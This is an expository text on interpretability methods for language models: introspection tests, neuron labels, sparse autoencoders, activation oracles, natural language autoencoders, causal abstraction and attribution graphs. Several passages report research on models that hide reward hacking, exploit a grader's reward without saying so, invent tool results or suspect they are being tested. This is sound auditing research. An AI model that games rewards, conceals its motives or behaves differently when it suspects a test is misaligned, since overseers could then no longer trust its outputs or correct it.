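### Experiments on introspection

To show that a model can report on an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is and ensure that the text does not reveal it. They can do this by creating the state through training. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly chosen weights for each attribute. The training examples contained only choices, yet the models could later report the weights fairly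 accurately. Further training on accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate, including for choices that this training had not covered.

Because the weights are random, a model couldn't have learned them from anything it has read about flats, so common sense can't explain its report. But this doesn't show how the model produces the report. Training may have given it a general tendency to treat quiet surroundings as important, which affects both its choices and its descriptions of its preferences. The report would then be accurate about how the model usually chooses without drawing on the computation behind any one choice.

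Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey recorded the activity pattern that a concept produced in Claude models, added it to their activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Sometimes a model reported one and correctly named the concept before writing anything else that might have revealed it. Since the conversation contained no clue to the concept, the report must have depended on the altered activations, which shows more than consistency between outputs.

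The best models succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, and only when the pattern was added at a suitable strength and in a suitable layer. Nothing like this addition happens when a model answers a question normally. Detecting one artificially strengthened concept is also much easier than explaining an ordinary answer, for which a model would have to pick out, from everything active at the time, the few things that affected that answer.

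## Descriptions of a model's internal activity in words

Language models can rarely report on their own internal states, so researchers have looked for other ways to describe a model's activations in words. In most of these methods, a second language model writes the description. The description can read like a self-explanation, but because it is based on activations, it could support claims about what the model's internal states represent.

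### Labels for single neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated way to label neurons, the units of a language model. GPT-4 read passages of text together with the activity of a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and wrote a label for the neuron. It then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's real activity, the higher the label scored (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*).

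OpenAI published labels written by GPT-4 for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The great majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its labels based on the neurons' responses to them.

A label with a high score can still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to any surname, and GPT-4 labels it "politicians" based on examples from political news. The label would predict the neuron's activity well in other political news but badly in a football report.

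Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's neuron labels more strictly. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. They then intervened on the neuron to check whether the concept affects the model's output through it. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. Huang and colleagues also questioned whether single neurons are the right things to label.

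### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores more things than it has neurons, directions are better candidates for labels. The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a restricted code. A sparse autoencoder for activations learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, ... and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

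ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant pattern, and fₖ is the strength of direction k, which is zero for most directions and never negative. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

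The penalty favours short descriptions, even when they are wrong. In the two-unit network described earlier, a cat and a bridge together produced the pattern (0.19, 0.59). A sparse autoencoder that had learned the network's five directions could rebuild this pattern from the cat and bridge directions, each at a strength of 1, or from the car direction alone at a strength of 0.62. The penalty would lead it to use the car direction, although the pattern came from a cat and a bridge. Such ambiguities should be much rarer in a large layer.

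Many of the directions that sparse autoencoders find seem to match concepts, people, places or grammatical patterns. But training doesn't name them, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or a language model has to read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and decide what they have in common. The usual test of a name is again how well it predicts the direction's activity. This test can't distinguish the right name from the name of something that tends to occur alongside the concept. Sparse autoencoders give researchers better directions to label, but each label still needs the same checks.

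### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Training requires questions with known answers. Researchers may, for example, instruct the other model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about what that model will discuss.

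The oracle can then answer questions whose answers nobody can check, but it may do so by guessing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. One explained a reply about bypassing electronic locks with an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle scored 0.55 when predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, where guessing would score 0.5.

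Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, found a more misleading failure. They gave an oracle the activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it read a mathematics problem. The oracle wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer, and it did so about as often when Qwen3-8B got the problem badly wrong as when it did not. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it independently, but a reader would have taken its solution for Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

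### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which converts an activation into a written description and then rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The method needs no questions or known answers. Its descriptions are in ordinary English and replace the sparse autoencoder's list of directions, so nobody has to name the directions afterwards.

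The system consists of two modified copies of a model. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They scale h to length 1. The first copy, called the *verbalizer*, receives a request to describe an activation, with h inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages, z. The second copy, called the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to and including h's layer. It uses only z to produce an estimate of h, written ĥ(z).

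Both copies train to reduce the same error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The average covers many activations and descriptions. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller errors. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the same descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

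FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5, and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would have an FVE of 1.

L does not require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could learn to use meaningless words as a code, and in some early experiments the text did turn into gibberish while the FVE rose. Anthropic prevents this with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice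 of words close to what it learned in the warm start.

The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### Discoveries made with the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions relate to what a model does by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers calculated the difference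 Δ between them. They then altered Claude's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made Claude more likely to write about mice. In another experiment that avoided this problem, a user asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and altered the activation to match. Claude then gave odd numbers more often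 than it did after a random change, although the edit didn't specify which number to choose. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

The descriptions also helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other conversations, each with a different language. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data. This is strong support for the method because the faulty data existed independently of the descriptions.

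Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. An AI auditor tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent without them, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

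### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. One for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in it. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. False statements usually fit the general subject, as that one did. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* that 64 per cent of the claims about themes made by Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 were plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about named things and 24 per cent of those about details.

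Claims are more often true when they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore advises reading for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For all four, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model given only one of them could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

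Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained three new systems and found that it rose as rebuilding improved. They also proved that some true information earns no reward. Even an ideal reconstructor can only reduce the average error for a description z to

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four. But the remaining two still average to zero, so the lowest possible error is 2, exactly as it was without the description.

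Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor choose between them. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

### Whether identifying a state explains it

Even a description without invented details might fail to explain anything. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an internal state without correctly saying what the state does. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. Someone could delete the second part, or replace it with the false statement that the model is estimating the reader's social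 class. The score would change only as far as the edit changed the rebuilt activation, so a false statement that barely changed that activation would score about as well as the true one.

In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's behaviour, which seems to be a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the researchers learned its effect by altering the model and watching the output, not from the rebuilding score. They add that the result doesn't settle what the original state was. It could have been a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the same change might have affected all of these in the same way.

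This reply seems right about the score, but it also points to a missing comparison. An edit adds new content to the model, which might change the output even if the original description was wrong. To rule this out, researchers can check whether a similar edit from an unrelated case works equally well. Hu and Greenblatt did this for a problem that Google's Gemma model had got wrong. The description suggested that Gemma had looked for the wrong kind of number. When they edited this mistake out of the description and altered Gemma's activation to match, Gemma gave the right answer. But the corresponding change from another problem also worked 17 per cent of the time, so part of the effect may have had nothing to do with the mistake.

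The objection is weakened by the overlap between identifying a state and saying what it does. "About to write 'rabbit'" describes a state's role, but it probably also helps identify the state, since activations that lead to "rabbit" should differ from those that lead to "mouse". Rebuilding the activation would then reward the verbalizer for getting the role right. The objection is stronger against claims about motives and causes, such as the claim that a model added a line to its code to mislead a grader, because many different motives could fit the same activation.

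Claims of that kind are also the hardest to check independently. Anthropic used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. The descriptions indicated such suspicion on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. The rate generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state must track the difference between tests and ordinary use. But that state could represent artificial wording or a familiar question format rather than suspicion, and the rate would still fall as the prompts became more realistic.

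### Tests of what the score rewards

Zhang and Turner tested the rebuilding score directly by training two autoencoders to describe the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. For one autoencoder's warm start, they used summaries that Claude wrote under instructions to make every statement false. They trained the other in the normal way. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Warm start | Fraction of variance explained | Plausible claims |
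|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two systems rebuilt activations almost equally well, but one produced about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training also reduced the share of the normal system's claims that were plausible, which had been 21 per cent just after the warm start.

Such false descriptions probably worked because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was supposed to lie, and the part of a description that deals with the last word matters most for rebuilding the activation. A system trained only on that part reached an FVE of 0.67. One correct detail can therefore identify an activation well enough, even if the rest of the description is false.

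Training does remove useless text. In another version of the experiment, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 12 per cent of the main training, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested each claim in a description by changing it to a false alternative and rebuilding the activation from the edited text. Of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from one of Anthropic's released systems, only about 2 per cent made a noticeable difference when changed. The true proportion is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be there. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the rebuilding, but hiding their main words ruined it, so its accuracy seems to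 depend on the gist of the description.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched a real activation. It identified the right description in all 320 comparisons when the other came from a different conversation. When the other was a copy of the right description with one claim made false, it identified the right one in only 60 per cent of 35 cases. With so few cases, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

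These experiments mostly test claims about the text, which anyone can check. They show that a description can score well and still be wrong, even about the details that are supposed to identify an activation. They don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about what a state does.

### Descriptions and the causes of behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, came closer to testing claims about causes. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and changed the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma misdescribed the output of a short program that used the function randomNum(max, min). It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

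A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed change, and estimated whether the change would affect the behaviour. Access to natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. Two other predictors gave the same result. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped.

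The descriptions usually included both the thing the researchers changed and the behaviour it affected, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. This fits Šekrst and Geld's view that the descriptions identify what is present without explaining its role, though the predictor could not edit a description and watch the effect in this experiment.

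Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had better results with claims about content. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the texts. The descriptions evidently brought out information that the model held but couldn't report. In other tests, when Qwen invented a result because a tool was broken, the descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The paper's test for such phrases wrongly flagged only about 1 per cent of conversations in which Qwen had invented nothing.

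The same study included a question about whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen to give a wrong answer. Performance on this question stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped. One change was to reward accurate claims about the text briefly at the end of training. This made the descriptions more truthful, but doing it throughout training made them vague.

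Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, which would limit any method of this kind. The effect of an activation on the answer also depends on the layers above it, so even a perfect description of the activation could leave out how the model uses it.

Claims about the steps in a model's reasoning have been little more reliable. Hu and Greenblatt had models answer mathematics problems immediately, without written working, and looked for signs of a solution in the descriptions. On the easiest problems that Gemma got right, 76 per cent of the descriptions at least hinted at a suitable method or calculation, but only 16 per cent resembled a chain of reasoning. Even the hints may be guesses, because when another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote imitation descriptions after seeing only the problems, the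 activation could be reconstructed as well from the best of ten imitations as from the real description.

Šekrst and Geld propose separating the two kinds of claim in each description and testing each claim about a state's role individually. A researcher would edit the claim and rebuild the activation. If the activation stayed the same, the score would not support the claim, and the researcher would mark it as unverified. If it changed, the researcher could add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the output changed as the claim implied. Edits from unrelated cases would provide a comparison.

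## When a high-level account is true of a network's computation

An intervention can test an explanation only if the explanation predicts what the intervention will do. *Causal abstraction* is a theory about how to get that prediction. Under this theory, a simple model of a process is true of a detailed one if matching interventions on the two give matching results. Other researchers had used the theory to analyse weather patterns and human brains before *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed it for neural networks.

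### What has to match

To test a high-level account, researchers first write it as a *causal model*, a list of variables with a rule for setting each one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the account is that it adds the first two and then the third. The variables are the inputs x, y and z, the first sum s and the answer t. The rules are s = x + y and t = s + z. The network is also a causal model, with a variable for every unit and rules that come from its weights.

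An *alignment* links the two models by assigning each variable in the account its own group of units and a map that translates the group's activity into a value of the variable. For instance, it might assign s to four particular units and map a certain pattern of activity in them to the value 9. Units that belong to no group have no counterpart in the account.

Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the account, and τ the translation of the network's whole state into values of the account's variables. The account is an abstraction of the network if

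τ(network after i) = account after ω(i)

for every intervention that has a match. Someone can change the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the change and run the account instead. Both routes must end in the same place.

An account can meet this condition while leaving out almost everything the network does. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment is a combination of ignoring some units, merging others into groups, and treating different patterns of activity as the same value. They connect this merging of values to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too. An account that merges all the shades into "red" is less detailed but more accurate about the cause.

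The three readings of "it said dog because of the ears and the nose" differ in how many variables they need. A claim about dependence needs variables only for the input and the output. A claim about content adds a variable inside the network, such as "ears detected", and a claim about steps adds several in a definite order. With each added variable, more interventions have to match, so an account of the steps is easier to refute.

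### Swapping states between two runs

The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, or swap. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the state of one group of units from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The researcher predicts the result by making the same swap on the corresponding variable in the high-level account.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three numbers. In the high-level account, the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. For the inputs (1, 2, 3), the first sum is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), the first sum is 9. If the account is true, copying the state said to hold the first sum from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. A different answer would suggest that the state has a different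 role. If later layers ignored it, the answer would stay at 6. If it held only the first number, the answer would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the total of all three, the answer would be 15.

One successful swap is weak evidence for the account. If the state instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would also give 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the input to the second run, the swap would give 9 + 3 = 12 if the state holds the first sum, but 1 + 14 = 15 if it holds the sum of the last two numbers. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. The account is exactly true only if swapping the first sum succeeds for every pair, along with the corresponding swaps of the state that holds the third number.

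Swaps can also refute an account that gives the right answer for every input. One of the small networks in *Causal Abstraction* returns the larger of two positive numbers, p and q. Its three hidden units compute a = max(0, p − q), b = max(0, q − p) and c = p + q, and its output is (a + b + c)/2. For p = 7 and q = 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify this network to an account with two steps. The first determines which number is larger, which a and b together record, and the second returns that number.

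Suppose the second run has the inputs 2 and 9, so that a is 0 and b is 7. The account predicts that copying these two values into the first run will make the network treat the second number as the larger one and output 4. The network instead outputs (0 + 7 + 11)/2 = 9, so the account fails the theory's test, even though a probe could read perfectly from a and b which number was larger. The later computation uses the size of the difference between the numbers, not which is larger. An account that adds the difference to the sum and halves the result correctly predicts 9.

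### Scores for accounts that are partly true

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output agrees with the account's. If both runs use the same input, a swap changes nothing, so the score measures only how often the account and the network give the same answer. A surrogate's fidelity is this special case, so high fidelity reveals little about internal steps.

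Trained networks rarely fit an account perfectly. In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues examined two networks that judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Under the high-level account, a network compares matching words, then matching phrases, and combines the results step by step. A version of BERT answered 88 per cent of new questions correctly, and an older kind of network answered 46 per cent correctly. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the account and that the older network did not.

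An average score may not show which inputs an account is true for. Suppose a state holds the first sum for only half of all inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both runs use inputs from that half. Only a quarter of random pairs meet that condition, so an account that is completely true for half the inputs would score about 25 per cent.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) looked for such subsets in BERT. Its account used the relation in meaning between two words to decide whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers tried 36 locations in the network, picked the most promising, and found four large groups of examples among which the swaps succeeded. This is evidence that the account is true of part of BERT's behaviour, but the researchers chose these examples because the swaps succeeded, so the evidence would be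 stronger if swaps also succeeded among new examples of the same kinds.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let the user choose the score, which means deciding which interventions to count, how to compare the results, and whether to report an average or something else, such as the worst case. An average may be enough for a general picture of a network, but a hospital that relied on an account of how a model chose treatments would also want to know which kinds of patients the account failed for.

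### From Dallas to Austin

In the adding example, the researcher starts with an account and a guess about where the network stores each variable. Both are hard to find for a large language model, so Anthropic's researchers look for them with *attribution graphs*. The nodes in a graph are mainly directions that are active while the model processes one prompt, and the arrows show how strongly each direction raises or lowers the others and the output. The researchers name the directions by reading texts that activate them, then group related ones.

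Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". A person would probably explain this answer in two steps, first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might instead have memorised a link between the two cities.

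The graph contained a group of directions for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, and a separate group for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened but the capital group hardly changed. Suppressing the capital group hardly changed the Texas group. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the directions for California. When they suppressed the Texas directions in the original prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

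The two-step account predicts this result. If the answer had come only from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would have made no difference. The graph also shows direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model does have such a link. The model therefore answered "Austin" partly by way of Texas, and an account that gave this as the only route would be false.

This test was looser than the swaps in the adding example because the researchers could choose how strongly to suppress one group and activate the other, instead of copying exact values from the second run. Replacements that were not US states needed a stronger intervention than the others. A handful of successes on one prompt also can't show how often the model uses this route for other cities.

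A medical example similarly supports a human-style account. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". Directions for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it, and the pregnancy contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed these directions, the model suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. The explanation "it asked about her sight because it suspected pre-eclampsia" passes this test if "suspected" means only that an internal state representing the condition influenced the answer.

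In another case the evidence was less clear. The model recommended asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, and explained that this might reveal a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Directions for that condition contributed to the answer, but the man's symptoms activated them only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another, as its explanation suggested.

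### Adding without carrying

The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. It described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The attribution graph shows two sets of steps running in parallel. One uses approximate sizes to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

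When the researchers traced the answer within the conversation in which the model gave its explanation, they found the model using the same directions. This matters because the model might have used one method for a bare sum and another in conversation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) intervened on each path. When they suppressed the directions for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59, so the evidence against it comes from the model's internal states. The whole final-digit path weakened, but the approximate path stayed mostly intact, including its state for a total near 92. Suppressing the approximate path likewise didn't disturb the final digits. A person who carries has to finish the ones before the tens, so if the model were carrying, a disturbance in the ones should have spread to the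 tens.

The model's explanation was still partly right, because it did combine 6 and 9 as a separate step, apparently from a memorised table. The researchers' account isn't exact either. By the reasoning that explains 98, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, as if both numbers had ended in 6, but the model answered 91.

The model also uses the step that combines 6 and 9 when it isn't asked for a sum. In a list of references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and the same direction for "6 plus 9" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A label invented to fit one arithmetic problem would be unlikely to let them predict this result, so the result is good evidence that the label correctly describes what the direction represents.

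### The surrogate behind the graphs

An attribution graph describes a surrogate rather than the language model itself. A transformer alternates between *attention* layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers that process the information at each word. The surrogate keeps the attention layers and replaces the others with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This network is trained to reproduce the replaced layers' output using only a few active directions at a time, much as a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million directions.

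The surrogate misses a good deal. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer model, and the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50 per cent of prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the model was at least 80 per cent confident, so the surrogate would probably do better on ordinary text. Its average error in rebuilding the output of the replaced layers was 11.5 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for Haiku's surrogate.

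To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the surrogate missed and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the real model. The corrected surrogate then gives exactly the real model's output. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The added parts have no labels, and the graph can't explain why the attention layers moved one piece of information and not another.

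A better check is to disturb the surrogate and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of steps than for a single step.

The cross-layer surrogate can also leave out steps. When the model had to complete the analogy that begins with Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, a surrogate that treats each layer separately showed a chain of seven steps through directions for Copenhagen. It also showed states for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other as the computation went on. The cross-layer surrogate reduced the chain to directions in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the model actually works back and forth between the city and the country, the graph misrepresents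 the steps.

Šekrst and Geld point out that in the Dallas experiment the altered directions belonged to the surrogate, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model. If the surrogate misdescribed the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. Lindsey and colleagues also named and grouped the directions before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. The intervention is evidence only for the steps of the graph that it tested.

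Even with these tools, Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. The graphs are good evidence that human-style accounts are sometimes true of a language model, but they can't show how often.

### Maps that can make any account succeed

In the adding example, each variable had its own units. Real networks often spread several variables over the same units, so researchers have to change a layer's coordinates before they swap values. For example, two units might hold two values mixed by a 20-degree rotation. A researcher can reverse the rotation to separate the values, swap only one, and then reapply the rotation to return the result to the network. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds a suitable rotation automatically by training it to make as many swaps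 as possible succeed.

A map trained to pass the test may pass for the wrong reason. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that gives the right answers is an abstraction of every network that also gives them. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. It also assumes that the network has room to line up its layers with the algorithm's steps. Large language models meet these conditions at least approximately.

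The adding network shows roughly why this happens. If every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies all three numbers, whatever the network has done with them. A complicated enough map can then act as a lookup table. It can recode the activations so that replacing one part of the code for (1, 2, 3) with the same part from (4, 5, 6) gives an activation that makes the network output 12. The swap works because the map contains the sums of the first two numbers, even if the network never added them.

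Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The high-level algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. A flexible map scored 100 per cent on untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. On the smallest models, it scored lower after training than before, although neither version could do the task. Even a causal test can therefore seem to find an algorithm in a network that has learned nothing, which extends the lesson of the dead salmon to interventions.

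The theorem doesn't apply if maps are restricted to simple ones, such as rotations. In the same experiment, the score with a simple map rose roughly in step with the model's ability, and came close to perfect only when training had finished. But restricting maps this way is hard to justify because it assumes that networks store information in directions, and there is growing evidence that they store some of it in more complicated ways. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer not to build this assumption into the theory and want to determine by experiment which maps are useful. Sutter and colleagues reply that this is difficult if the experimental method already depends on a choice of map, and they recommend judging each case separately.

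One reason to prefer simple maps, however all the information is stored, is that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can immediately use anything a weighted sum can recover. If only an elaborate map can find the first sum, the network would need a comparable amount of computation to use it, and it is doubtful that the sum is available at that point. A network can unpack complicated codes over several layers, so this argument doesn't rule out elaborate maps, but anyone who needs one has to justify it.

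A convincing result needs a map that works on new inputs, as well as the usual comparison with an untrained network. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, the score was low, apparently because the map had memorised facts about particular names.

This objection applies less to the Dallas result, because nobody trained a map to make "California" lead to "Sacramento". The directions came from a surrogate trained to imitate the model's layers on general text, and the researchers grouped them before the test.

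### More than one account of the same network

Even with suitable maps, more than one account may fit a network. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. If so, passing the test doesn't show that an account is the only true one.

More than one high-level account can be true of the same network, which is harmless when the accounts differ only in detail. Sutter and colleagues tested small networks that received two pairs of items and had to determine whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or neither did. One algorithm compared the items within each pair and then compared the two results. Another compared only the first pair as a separate step and did everything else at once. Both can be true of the same network because the second algorithm is the first with one variable left out.

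Two accounts can also both be true if they describe parallel routes to the same answer. A network could add x and y in one place and y and z in another, then use both sums to reach its answer. An account of either sum would be wrong only if it claimed to describe the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for almost every prompt they investigated. For example, when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reached "basketball" both through states for Jordan and through a general tendency to name a sport.

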